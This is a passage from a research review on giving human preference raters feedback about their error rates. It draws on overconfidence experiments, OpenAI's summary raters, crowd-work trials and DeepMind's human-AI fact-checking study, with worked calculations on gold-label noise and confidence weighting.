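Other experiments on quiz and test performance are more encouraging. Eberlein, Ludwig and Nafziger (2005), in *Effects of Feedback on Self-Assessment*, found that telling people how they compared with others changed their decisions and improved their self-assessment overall. Cheung and Johnstone (2017), in *True Overconfidence, Revealed through Actions*, measured confidence by having participants invest their earnings from a skill task, in some cases with a return that depended on how they ranked. As a group, participants were overconfident only when they had received minimal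 feedback on a trial task. Investments are useful evidence because people can lower a stated estimate to look modest, but they lose money if they invest against their real beliefs.

Feedback can improve people's estimates on average without helping the most overconfident. *Misperceiving bad news*, a working paper still in progress, found that feedback helped underconfident and moderately overconfident people estimate their performance better, but strongly overconfident people seemed to ignore it. They did lower their estimates, but so did equally overconfident people who received no feedback.

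Anyone testing feedback on raters needs a comparison group of similar raters who get none. Raters who once give an extremely high estimate of how well they did have usually felt unusually good about that batch, and they tend to give a lower estimate next time whatever anyone tells them. If a developer sends feedback only to the most overconfident raters and their confidence falls, this tendency may explain the whole drop.

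### How bad news fades

The slips in Santa Barbara had an effect within minutes. Zimmermann (2019), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, looked at the effect of feedback a month later. His participants, mostly students in Bonn, solved ten pattern puzzles of a kind common in IQ tests. He then grouped each participant with nine earlier ones and asked them how likely they were to rank in the top half of the group.

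Zimmermann gave each participant feedback by picking three of the other nine people in her group at random and telling her whether she had ranked above or below each one. He counted the news as good if she had beaten at least two. Someone who ranked fifth of ten would get good news about 60% of the time and bad news about 40%, depending only on who was picked. Comparing equally able people who received different news therefore shows the effect of the news itself.

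Some participants stated their beliefs again on the same day, and others after a month. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in their stated chance of ranking in the top half.

| News | Same day | One month later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | +11 | +11 |
| Bad | −14 | −4 |

After a month, bad news had lost about three quarters of its effect, while good news had lost none. Another 52 people, who got no feedback, were on average exactly as confident after a month as before, so people don't simply become more confident with time.

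To find out why, Zimmermann asked another 119 people what feedback they had received. Twenty minutes later, all but one remembered correctly. After a month, 91% of those with good news could say how many of the three people they had beaten, compared with 50% of those with bad news. A quarter of the people with bad news said they couldn't recall, though a correct guess would have earned them €2 and a wrong one would have cost nothing.

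People who misremembered bad news tended to recall a better result than they had received. This is weak evidence by itself, since someone who had beaten none of the three could only misremember the result as better. The difference in how often people remembered correctly is more convincing.

When Zimmermann paid much more for correct recall, people remembered bad news better, which suggests that they had suppressed the memories rather than lost them. Bad news also had a clearly larger effect after a month when he told people in advance that he would ask for their beliefs again and pay for accuracy. A developer could copy this fairly cheaply by telling raters that they will be asked to predict their next error rate. The developer could also keep raters' last few error rates on their work screen so that they don't have to remember them.

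It is less clear whether people also resist bad news when they first hear it. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues tracked the beliefs of 656 students as they received repeated, imprecise feedback on an IQ test, and found that the students gave good news more weight than bad. Zimmermann found only weak evidence of this on the day of the feedback, and notes that several other recent experiments found none.

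### Managers, investors and truckers

Outside the laboratory, people often stay overconfident even after years of seeing their results. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed repeatedly for large rewards and learned how they had ranked each time. The managers still predicted that they would do better than they did. They also remembered their past results as better than they were, and those with the most flattering memories tended to be the most overconfident. In an early summary of the study, Raymond, Huffman and Shvets (2017) describe the feedback as very detailed and reject the idea that the managers used their past results efficiently.

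Private investors seem to do much the same. For *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, Fernbach and Walters (2021) recruited about 900 of them for three studies, with 401 in the first. In two of the studies, investors recalled their most important recent trades and later looked up the real returns, which were lower than they had remembered. Investors whose memories were further off were also more overconfident and traded more often. Some investors inflated the returns on trades they remembered, and some selectively forgot trades. Each of these errors was separately associated with overconfidence.

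These studies can't establish whether flattering memories make managers overconfident or confident managers misremember their past results to match their opinion of themselves. Zimmermann's experiment makes the first explanation more plausible, because people received bad news at random and its effect on their beliefs faded along with their memory of it.

Overconfidence can also arise without self-deception. *Rationally misplaced confidence* (Lemoine, 2024) shows mathematically that perfect reasoners can become and stay overconfident on average if trying harder makes their results depend more on luck. People who think they are good at something try harder, so their results are noisier and they learn from them more slowly than people who underrate themselves.

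Suppose two raters are both right on 75% of items, but one believes it is 85% and the other 65%. If, in a month, the overconfident rater moves a fifth of the way towards the truth and the underconfident rater moves halfway, they will believe 83% and 70%. Their average belief goes from correct to 1.5 points too high. Lemoine suggests that this uneven correction could explain why long-haul truckers, who on average overestimate how many miles they will drive in the coming week, lose their overconfidence only slowly as they gain experience.

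Preference raters probably face the opposite situation. If a rater who thinks well of himself takes on more items, the developer can check more of them and measure his error rate more precisely. Lemoine's theory then predicts that overconfident raters will learn faster than underconfident ones. If raters are still overconfident after months of feedback, memory is the more likely reason.

### Whether people did better afterwards

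There is little evidence on the second question. Grossman and Owens studied beliefs, but they also recorded quiz scores. People who got slips about their own performance scored 0.52 questions higher on the second quiz than on the first, while people who got slips about someone else's performance scored 0.41 higher. Nearly all of the improvement therefore seems to have come from practice, or from which results the researchers had to leave out because of a scoring mistake. The groups were too small to rule out an effect of about one question in either direction.

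The slips telling people their scores are unlikely to have helped much, because knowing that you got about five of ten puzzles right doesn't show you how to solve any of them. It might or might not make you try harder next time. In *Misperceiving bad news*, negative feedback seemed to reduce people's motivation, and they did worse in the second round.

Motivation may depend on what a person concludes from his results. *Confidence in Knowledge or Confidence in the Ability to Learn* describes an experiment that separately changed people's beliefs about how much they knew and how well they could learn. Confidence in their ability to learn made people more willing to make an effort, while confidence in what they already knew made the more knowledgeable people less willing. A good rater who hears that he makes more mistakes than he thought might therefore work harder if he believes he can improve,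 but less hard if he decides he is bad at rating.

### The same labels with less confidence

Take the earlier example of a rater who is right on 75% of items and, after feedback, lowers his stated confidence from 90% to 75% without changing a single label. One common way to score stated confidence is to count a correct label as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and average the squared differences from what he said. A lower score is better. Before the feedback, his score is

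0.75 × (1 − 0.90)² + 0.25 × (0 − 0.90)² = 0.21

and afterwards it is

0.75 × (1 − 0.75)² + 0.25 × (0 − 0.75)² = 0.1875

The improvement of 0.0225 is the square of 0.15, the 15 points by which he had overestimated his accuracy, and it comes entirely from calibration. He is as accurate as before, and he is no better at telling his right labels from his wrong ones, because he gives them all the same confidence. A reward model trained only on his choices would be the same.

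A rater choosing between two answers has a reason to switch only if his confidence in his first choice falls below 50%, so a drop from 90% to 75% gives him no reason to switch.

Calibration can still improve the final label, even if no rater changes his choice, when a developer pools several raters and weights them by confidence. If raters' errors are independent, the best weight for each is the logarithm of his odds of being right. A rater who says 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.2, while one who says 75% has odds of 3 to 1 and a weight of 1.1. If our rater says 90% and two colleagues say 75%, though all three are right 75% of the time, his vote exactly cancels theirs when they both disagree with him, and the developer has to toss a coin. Once he also says 75%, the two colleagues win, and they are right in three quarters of such cases. Over all items, this raises the share of correct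 pooled labels from about 80% to 84%.

### What a rater would have to do differently

A rater's own labels improve only if he acts on his new doubts. Suppose he labels 100 items and gets 45 of the 50 easy ones and 30 of the 50 hard ones right, for 75% overall.

The most obvious response for a rater is to spend more time on the hard items. If closer reading raises his accuracy on them from 60% to 70%, his total rises to 80 out of 100. If he can't tell which items are hard, he has to spread the extra time over all of them, and much of it goes to items he would have got right anyway.

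The rater could also skip items. Skipping the hard ones raises his accuracy on the rest from 75% to 90%, but skipping 50 at random leaves it at 75%. Even when skipping raises accuracy, the developer gets no labels for the comparisons that people find difficult, and the reward model may need those most.

Asking for help avoids that loss. If he passes the 50 hard items to a colleague who gets 80% of them right, the total rises to 85. To do this, he has to believe she is better at them than he is, so this is one case where a rater's beliefs about others directly affect his labels. A rater who has lowered his opinion of everyone along with his opinion of himself may see no reason to ask.

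All three responses depend on discrimination, which here means being less confident on hard items than on easy ones. A rater who asks for help whenever he is less than 80% sure would never ask if he were 90% sure of everything. If feedback lowered his confidence to 75% on everything, he would ask about all 100 items, including the 50 on which he needs little help. To prevent this, feedback would have to lower his confidence more on the hard items than on the easy ones. Most of these experiments collected estimates of a total score or a rank, which can't show whether it does.

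The remaining possibility is for raters to learn what their errors have in common. A rater who discovers that he tends to miss false claims in long, fluent answers can start checking for them. He then gets items right that he used to get wrong, without labeling fewer items or relying on anyone else. He can't learn such a pattern from a single error rate.

### A rate, a breakdown, the answers or a rank

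Suppose the hard items are the ones where the shorter answer is better, and the developer has gold labels for all 100 items. He could give the rater four kinds of feedback.

| Kind of feedback | What the rater might learn |
| --- | --- |
| Overall error rate | 25 of his 100 labels were wrong |
| Rate by type of item | 5 of 50 were wrong when the longer answer was better, 20 of 50 when the shorter one was |
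| Correct answer after each item | On this item he chose B, and the gold label is A |
| Rank | He is 30th of 60 raters |

Telling raters their overall accuracy is the most direct remedy for overestimation, and overall accuracy is also the easiest feedback to measure. If a rater is right on 75% of items in the long run, their measured accuracy on 100 checked items will usually fall between about 66% and 84%. On 20 items, it could easily be between 55% and 90%.

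Breaking the errors down by type takes many checked items, since five types would leave only 20 items each. It also works best with types that a rater can recognise while he works. In the example, he can't use the figures in the table directly because he doesn't know in advance which answer is better, but he does know which one he is about to choose. He was right 45 of the 65 times he chose the longer answer (69%) and 30 of the 35 times he chose the shorter one (86%). The useful advice is therefore to look again whenever he prefers the longer answer. Switching automatically would make his labels worse, since he is still right more than half the time when he chooses the longer one.

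A rater can use correct answers to work out such patterns himself, including ones the developer hasn't thought of. The answers may not change how much he trusts himself, since they made little difference in experiments by Yonah and Kessler and by Moore and Healy.

Wrong gold labels do more damage in item-by-item feedback than in an overall accuracy rate, because the rater may learn from each one. If a rater is right on 75% of items, the gold labels are right on 90%, and the errors are independent, the two will differ on 30% of items, and the correction will be wrong in a quarter of those cases. If the rater improves to 90%, half of the corrections will be wrong. Further feedback would then mostly teach the rater to copy the gold labels, including any preference for longer responses among the people who wrote them.

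Telling raters their rank addresses overplacement but may not reduce overestimation. A rater who hears that he is 30th of 60 can still believe he is right on 90% of items if he thinks the average rater is too. Good news about rank could even make overestimation worse. If a rater is right on 70% of items but thinks he is right on 80%, he may raise his estimate to 85% after hearing that he is in the top half. Zimmermann's results suggest that the increase would last longer than a correction.

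Grossman and Owens suspect that comparisons with others lead people to process feedback in a self-serving way, since they found little of this bias when people received plain scores. This is unproven, because Zimmermann's participants did compare themselves with others and showed only weak signs of the bias on the day they got feedback. But a plain error rate also shows how often a rater is wrong, which matters more for labels than how the rater compares with others.

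If developers don't give raters figures on their accuracy, raters may compare impressions with each other. Oprea and Yuksel (2021), in *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, showed people who had taken an IQ test how well a partner with a similar score thought he had done, and let partners watch each other's beliefs change. People responded very unevenly to their partners' beliefs, and their bias became much worse. Objective public signals about performance had no such effect. Two overconfident raters who discuss how well they are doing could reassure each other in the same way, even if each would have accepted a measured error rate.

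## OpenAI's summary raters and their measured errors

OpenAI kept unusually full records on the raters who helped train its models to summarise Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how the researchers trained these raters, what feedback they gave them and how often raters and researchers disagreed. The researchers didn't compare raters who got feedback with raters who got none, so the project can't show whether feedback helped. But the records show how far a rater's measured error rate can be from the true one.

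### How the raters worked

In an earlier project, raters judged something other than what the researchers wanted them to judge, and the model learned to write summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore defined a good summary by their own judgement and trained raters to agree with it.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few raters, then wrote instructions for a larger group. New raters came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies. They completed paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.

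Before reading the post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed once they knew the story. They then recorded their choice on a nine-point scale of confidence that one summary was better than the other.

Most comparisons went to a single rater, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used the shared questions to measure agreement and to show raters where they had disagreed. Raters could also discuss hard comparisons in a shared chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasional video calls. OpenAI paid raters by the hour and dismissed the weakest over time.

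The feedback that Stiennon and colleagues describe was therefore mostly about individual comparisons, not error rates. Through the chat room and shared questions, these raters also had more information about their colleagues than most raters have. But the researchers don't report raters' estimates of their own or others' accuracy, so we can't tell who was overconfident.

### How often people agreed

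The margins in the table are one standard error.

| Who agreed with whom | Comparisons | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters with researchers | Summaries from one basic model | 77% ± 2 |
| Researchers with each other | Summaries from one basic model | 73% ± 4 |
| Raters with researchers | Training data | 73% ± 3 |
| Raters with each other | Training data | 72% |

The researchers measured raters' accuracy only on comparisons where both people had a preference, so agreement on all comparisons would probably be lower.

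Raters agreed with the researchers 4 points more often than the researchers agreed with each other. That gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it could easily be chance. The safest reading is that the trained raters were about as good at this task as the people who had trained them.

Agreement also depended heavily on how hard the summaries were to compare. It ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. Researchers' agreement with each other ranged from about 65% to 80% depending on difficulty alone, so much of the spread among raters may also have come from difficulty. A rater who is told he was wrong on 35% of his labels may have been given hard comparisons.

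When researchers had discussed the comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may have corrected careless mistakes, but agreement would also rise if one researcher persuaded the other of something false.

### What a 23% error rate would have meant

Suppose OpenAI had told its raters that they were wrong on 23% of items, because they agreed with the researchers on 77%. The researchers' labels serve as the gold labels here, and they contained mistakes too. If each researcher is right with probability g and their errors are independent, the agreement formula given earlier becomes

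g² + (1 − g)² = 0.73

which gives g ≈ 0.84. For a researcher and a rater who is right with probability r, it becomes

0.84r + 0.16(1 − r) = 0.77

which gives r ≈ 0.90. A rater who is told that he errs on 23% of items may therefore err on only about 10%. When he and a researcher disagree, the researcher is the one who is wrong more than 60% of the time.

This is only an illustration. The standard errors of the agreement rates carry over to the accuracy estimates, which are roughly 84% ± 3 for researchers and 90% ± 5 for raters. The rater's true error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 19% at two standard errors. The training data suggest that it is higher than 10%, since raters there agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies that they were wrong on about 17% of items.

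Telling a good rater his error rate against these gold labels could make him worse at judging his own accuracy. If he correctly believes he is right on 90% of items and then accepts the measured 77%, he becomes underconfident by 13 points. Even a rater who never made a mistake would be told he was wrong on 16% of items.

A developer who knows how accurate the gold labels are can correct for this:

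true accuracy = 0.5 + (agreement with gold labels − 0.5) / (2g − 1)

The developer could instead score raters only on items where two researchers independently made the same choice. Under the same assumptions, that choice is right about 96% of the time, and a rater with 90% accuracy would be told he was wrong on 13% of items. But researchers tend to agree on easy items, so the rater might do worse on the rest of his work than this feedback suggests.

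Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary that came with it. This surprised the researchers, so they looked at 143 of these judgements. In 20, the raters had scored the opening sentences at least 3 points higher on a seven-point scale. Their explanations made sense, because 13 of the 20 human summaries left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article. A developer who used the human summaries as gold labels would have wrongly marked these raters as mistaken.

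### Errors that everyone makes

The calculation assumes that people err independently, and one result allows a rough check. On training comparisons with enough shared labels, Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three raters, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If raters and researchers are each right on 83% of items and err independently, a majority of three raters will be right on about 92% and should agree with a researcher on 78%, which is close to the measured 77%.

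However, the check can't detect mistakes that raters and researchers share. Suppose everyone is drawn to the same wrong answer on 10% of items, and the calculation really measures how often people give the popular answer. A rater who gives the popular answer 90% of the time is then right on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

of items, so he errs on 18% of them and not 10%. All the agreement rates stay the same.

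The calculation also overestimates accuracy when items differ in difficulty. If researchers are right on 95% of the easy half of the items and 65% of the hard half, they will agree with each other on 72.5%, which is about what OpenAI measured. Their average accuracy is 80%, but the formula gives almost 84%.

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports a mistake that many raters seem to share. The researchers had language models answer the same kinds of request in different tones, such as cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers who hadn't seen the instructions about tone marked the errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers themselves checked 300 answers for each type of error.

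The crowd workers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Inattention is unlikely to be the main reason, because similar workers in an earlier experiment by Hosking and colleagues gave a lower rating to an answer meant for a different request more than 97% of the time.

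If the people who write the gold labels also trust an assertive tone, error-rate feedback will reinforce the same mistake in raters. This was probably less of a problem for OpenAI's raters, since the summaries were only a sentence or two long and raters could check them against the post.

### Using confidence without trusting it

The points on OpenAI's nine-point scale had no fixed meaning, so one rater's 7 might be as reliable as another's 9. Stiennon and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each rater, above which they expected the rater's labels to match the researchers' own choices 80% of the time on average. An overconfident rater would get a higher threshold than an equally accurate but modest one. This corrects for overconfidence even if raters don't know they are overconfident.

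The researchers used the thresholds to choose which labels to test their reward models on. Training only on the high-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, so low-confidence labels were worth keeping even though they were less useful. Removing raters who agreed less often with others did not help either.

These results are less surprising given that a reward model can learn from many labels that are each right 60% of the time, since most of them still favour the better summary. OpenAI had already dismissed its weakest raters, so the results don't show that screening is useless. They do show that raters' confidence contained some information, which supports UK AISI's idea of giving uncertain labels less weight. But Stiennon and colleagues describe tests only of keeping or dropping labels, not of giving them intermediate weights.

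Weighting votes is riskier if a developer accepts raters' confidence without checking it. Suppose three raters label the same item and make independent errors, and the developer again weights each vote by the logarithm of the rater's odds of being right.

| Rater | True accuracy | Stated confidence | Weight from stated confidence | Weight from true accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 75% | 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
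| Ben | 75% | 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Carl | 60% | 95% | 2.94 | 0.41 |

Anna and Ben have a combined weight of 2.20 when they agree, so Carl outvotes them with his 2.94. The panel always follows Carl and is right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote would be right when Anna and Ben are both right, or when one of them is right and Carl is too:

0.75 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.79

Once Carl claims to be more than 90% sure, his vote overrides Anna's and Ben's even when they agree. If the developer instead uses the raters' true accuracies, Carl decides only when Anna and Ben disagree, which gives the same result as a simple majority. Compared with that result, believing Carl lowers the panel's accuracy by 19 percentage points in this example.

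A developer can replace Carl's stated confidence with his measured accuracy even if the gold labels are noisy. If those labels are right on 84% of items and the errors are independent, Anna and Ben will appear right on 67% of items and Carl on 57%. All three weights shrink, but Anna's is still about 2.6 times Carl's, compared with 2.7 times if the gold labels were perfect. Noisy gold labels therefore do much less harm when a developer uses them to weight raters than when he presents the results to raters as their error rates.

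OpenAI could rarely have used such a panel, because it usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. With single labels, weights would instead change how much each label affects the reward model.

### When there may be no error to measure

All these calculations assume that one summary is better than the other. Stiennon and colleagues give an example where that is doubtful, which they chose because raters disagreed about it. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary mentions both her problems with her bridal party and her doubts about trying on dresses, though she never quite said she had those doubts. The other is accurate but covers only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law.

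Four raters chose the first summary and three the second. The instructions gave more weight to capturing the essence of a post than to accuracy, but set no hard rules for such trade-offs. If a researcher prefers the first summary, the three raters who chose the second have made an "error". They would learn from feedback how this researcher weighs coverage against accuracy, which is useful if OpenAI wants them to do the same, but they would learn little about whether they had read carefully.

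Ghafouri and colleagues make the more basic objection that a rater may have no preference at all. In one dataset, the same person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, a person rated the harm of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and the harm of a differently worded version at 0. These are extreme cases. When people rated pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

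Their finding that the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts comes from such harm ratings, not from choices between two answers. They also simulated votes by panels of five. Panels drawn from only the more consistent half of the raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from only the less consistent half did so on 11. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore not be the only cause of the 18.6%.

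The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ in harmfulness, so a careful rater who notices the differences may look inconsistent. Someone who gives every prompt on the theme the maximum rating will look very consistent, which might partly explain why the consistent raters gave higher harm ratings on average.

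Even so, the objection limits what an error rate can mean. If a rater has no preference between two answers, his label can't misreport one, and disagreement with a gold label may show only that someone else had a preference. Stiennon and colleagues similarly think that researchers' labels probably shouldn't be the gold standard for tasks where people might disagree on what a model should do, and that people from the affected groups should help define good behaviour.

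A developer can estimate a rater's minimum error rate without gold labels by showing him some items twice. If one answer is better and the rater chooses A the first time and B the second, exactly one of his two labels is wrong. A rater who contradicts himself on 18% of repeated items was therefore wrong on at least 9% of those labels, and on more if he ever made the same mistake both times. This check is also useful with an overconfident rater who would otherwise blame the gold labels, because both conflicting answers are his own.

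Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that he doesn't just remember his answer. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 project. If a rater contradicts himself mostly on items where neither answer is clearly better, the developer should probably stop counting those contradictions as errors and leave them out of his feedback.

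### Trials of feedback on people at work

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned some preference raters to receive feedback on their error rates. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of online work.

In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (2011), Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to review six products they owned. One group got no feedback. Another assessed each of its own reviews with a checklist and a rating from 1 to 9. For a third group, an expert filled in the same form and added comments. The expert rated everyone's reviews without knowing which group they came from.

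| Group | People analysed | Expert's average rating | Change per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 49 | 5.69 | −0.03 |
| Self-assessment | 20 | 6.35 | +0.25 |
| Expert feedback | 36 | 6.01 | +0.10 |

Both kinds of assessment seemed to improve the reviews, and people who assessed themselves did at least as well as those who received the expert's assessment. But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The overall test for a difference between the groups gives a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the article reports it as below 0.05. Other crowd workers' ratings of the reviews did not differ significantly between the groups.

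Dropout rates also differed, at 78% for people who assessed themselves, 61% for those who got expert feedback and 47% for those who got none. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that weaker writers may have quit when they realised their work would be assessed, which would raise a group's average even if nobody learned anything. The improvement from one review to the next is better evidence of learning, because the analysis accounted for differences between writers. Only the self-assessment group clearly improved by this measure.

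That group also greatly overrated its work, giving its own reviews an average of 7.9 while the expert gave them 6.1. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated (0.20). People can apparently improve while still overestimating themselves. The checklist probably helped by reminding the group what a good review contains, such as a comparison with other products. A short checklist might help preference raters in the same way, even if it doesn't improve their calibration.

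The revised reviews got slightly higher ratings, but the expert's feedback included a checklist and comments as well as a score, so the experiment can't show what the score alone would have done. Writing also differs from choosing between two answers, because a writer can add a missing detail after reading a comment, while a rater who has missed a false claim has to find it before correcting the choice.

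A larger experiment bears more directly on what workers say about each other. In *Crowd Guilds*, Whiting, Gamage and colleagues recruited 300 people from Mechanical Turk for two weeks and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups assessed samples of each other's work without knowing whose it was. In one group, workers received the assessments, which determined their level in a "guild", a ranking that others could see. In the other group, workers never saw the assessments.

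Whiting and colleagues measured each worker's accuracy on tasks with gold labels. Workers in the guild group assessed each other more accurately, with less inflation, and gave each other more useful advice. So people may judge colleagues too generously when nothing depends on it and more accurately when it matters. But workers may inflate ratings out of kindness, in which case the ratings don't show what they believed. Guild members also reviewed each other's reviews, so the improvement could have come from that scrutiny rather than from the feedback on their own work.

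OpenAI could have run its own trial with little extra work, because its raters already answered shared questions. It could have sent error rates to a random half of the raters and compared the two halves on later questions. Errors in the gold labels would have hidden part of any benefit, though. If feedback raised raters' true accuracy from 75% to 80%, their agreement with researchers who are right on 84% of items would rise only from 67% to 70%. Detecting this would take more than twice as many checked labels as it would with perfect gold labels. Raters who got feedback could also have spoiled the comparison by telling the others what they learned in the shared chat room.

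## Google DeepMind's raters, bonuses and AI help

Telling raters how often they are wrong could improve labels by making them try harder, or by showing them when to rely on something more accurate than their own judgement. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested something close to each of these on people fact-checking chatbot answers. They offered some raters a bonus for accuracy and gave others help from an AI system.

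For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label. The raters came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. After a short tutorial and a quiz, each rater researched sentences online and decided whether they were accurate. Saying they couldn't judge a sentence counted as an error.

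Fact-checking is only part of choosing between two answers, but raters often make mistakes when they do it, as Hosking and colleagues found with assertive answers.

### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

The researchers also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to do the same job. This AI rater splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations as evidence, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs with formatting mistakes and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence. If the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 usable runs, the confidence is 61%.

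The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences. In the first experiment, 475 raters working without help were right on an average of 75.1%. The raters' majority answer was right on 80.6% of sentences (84.7% according to the paper's appendix), still below the AI.

But the AI did much worse when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right on 60.5%, and the raters' majority was right on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' verdicts on those 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest, which gave an accuracy of 89.3%. The gain over the AI alone is small because the 280 sentences make up only 14.6% of the set:

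0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be a little smaller on new sentences. If the AI rater were stronger than one built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, people might also outperform it on fewer sentences.

In this arrangement, raters don't need to know how accurate they are, because the developer decides who judges what. An overall error rate could even have misled them. A rater who is told that he is right on 75% of sentences and the AI on 88% may reasonably conclude that he should follow the AI, even though the AI is less accurate than he is on the sentences he receives.

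### Help that raters followed too far

Jain and colleagues next tested whether AI help would make raters more accurate on the sentences the AI was unsure about. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. A "debate" group saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

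The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for the groups with published totals. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
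| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Overall accuracy clearly improved only for raters who saw just the search results and evidence, which gave them quotations to work with but no verdict to copy. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong, even though the researchers had warned them that the AI could be misleading.

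If anything, the raters who lost accuracy this way trusted themselves too little, not too much, since they would have got more of those sentences right alone. Feedback that only lowered their confidence might have led them to copy even more of the AI's mistakes.

In a follow-up, raters who saw the search results and evidence reached 84.5% accuracy on the 280 sentences by majority vote, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. But the researchers had opened this experiment to everyone who had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

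A later wave makes this more likely. Raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% at the start, and the evidence no longer made a clear difference. Showing raters everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The paper doesn't mention telling raters their error rates at any stage, so they may have improved a good deal without this feedback. However, different people took part in different waves, and the better raters may have been more likely to return.

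### Paying for accuracy

Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus. Raters who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right would receive an extra payment equal to their hourly rate. A rating counted as right if it matched the gold label from trained fact-checkers, whether or not other raters agreed with it.

On the 280 sentences, the bonus made no clear difference to overall accuracy. Raters without AI help scored 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it. Those who saw the search results and evidence scored 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts also did slightly worse with the bonus, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

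The bonus may have helped on harder sentences. Among raters without AI help, it raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences the AI got wrong, which people also found harder. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers ran many tests. Judging by the overall figures, accuracy on the other sentences fell by about a percentage point.

Earlier research had found that higher pay for good performance reduces over-reliance on AI, but Jain and colleagues found no such effect. Among raters with a bonus, the odds of being right on sentences the AI got wrong were about a third as high for those who saw its reasoning and verdicts as for those who had no help.

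The bonus seemed to make raters spend longer on each sentence, but it didn't make them more accurate overall. This suggests that many of their errors came from not being able to tell whether a sentence was true. If so, telling a rater that a third of his ratings are wrong won't help much if it only makes him try harder.

The way the bonus worked limits the evidence for this. Suppose a rater judges 36 sentences and has a 67% chance of being right on each. His chance of reaching the 80% needed for the bonus is about 6%, but if he believes he is right 90% of the time, he will put it at about 98% and have little reason to try harder. An equally accurate rater who knows his true accuracy may not try harder either, because he thinks the bonus is out of reach. Paying a little for each correct rating would avoid both problems.

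Error-rate feedback might therefore change how raters respond to a bonus. The researchers asked raters how confident they were in each rating, so they could have looked for signs of this, but they didn't use the answers in their analysis.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, also found that a bonus didn't improve accuracy. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so they could control the errors. Half the participants could earn £0.75 on top of their £1.95 payment if they were among the most accurate 10%.

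People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions, and a bonus can't give them that understanding.

Beck and colleagues also suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed unattainable. For someone with a 10% chance of winning, it was worth 7.5 pence on average. The bonus was based on rank, so its appeal also depended on how accurate each person thought the others were. People who ranked themselves too high relative to the others would have overestimated their chance of winning.

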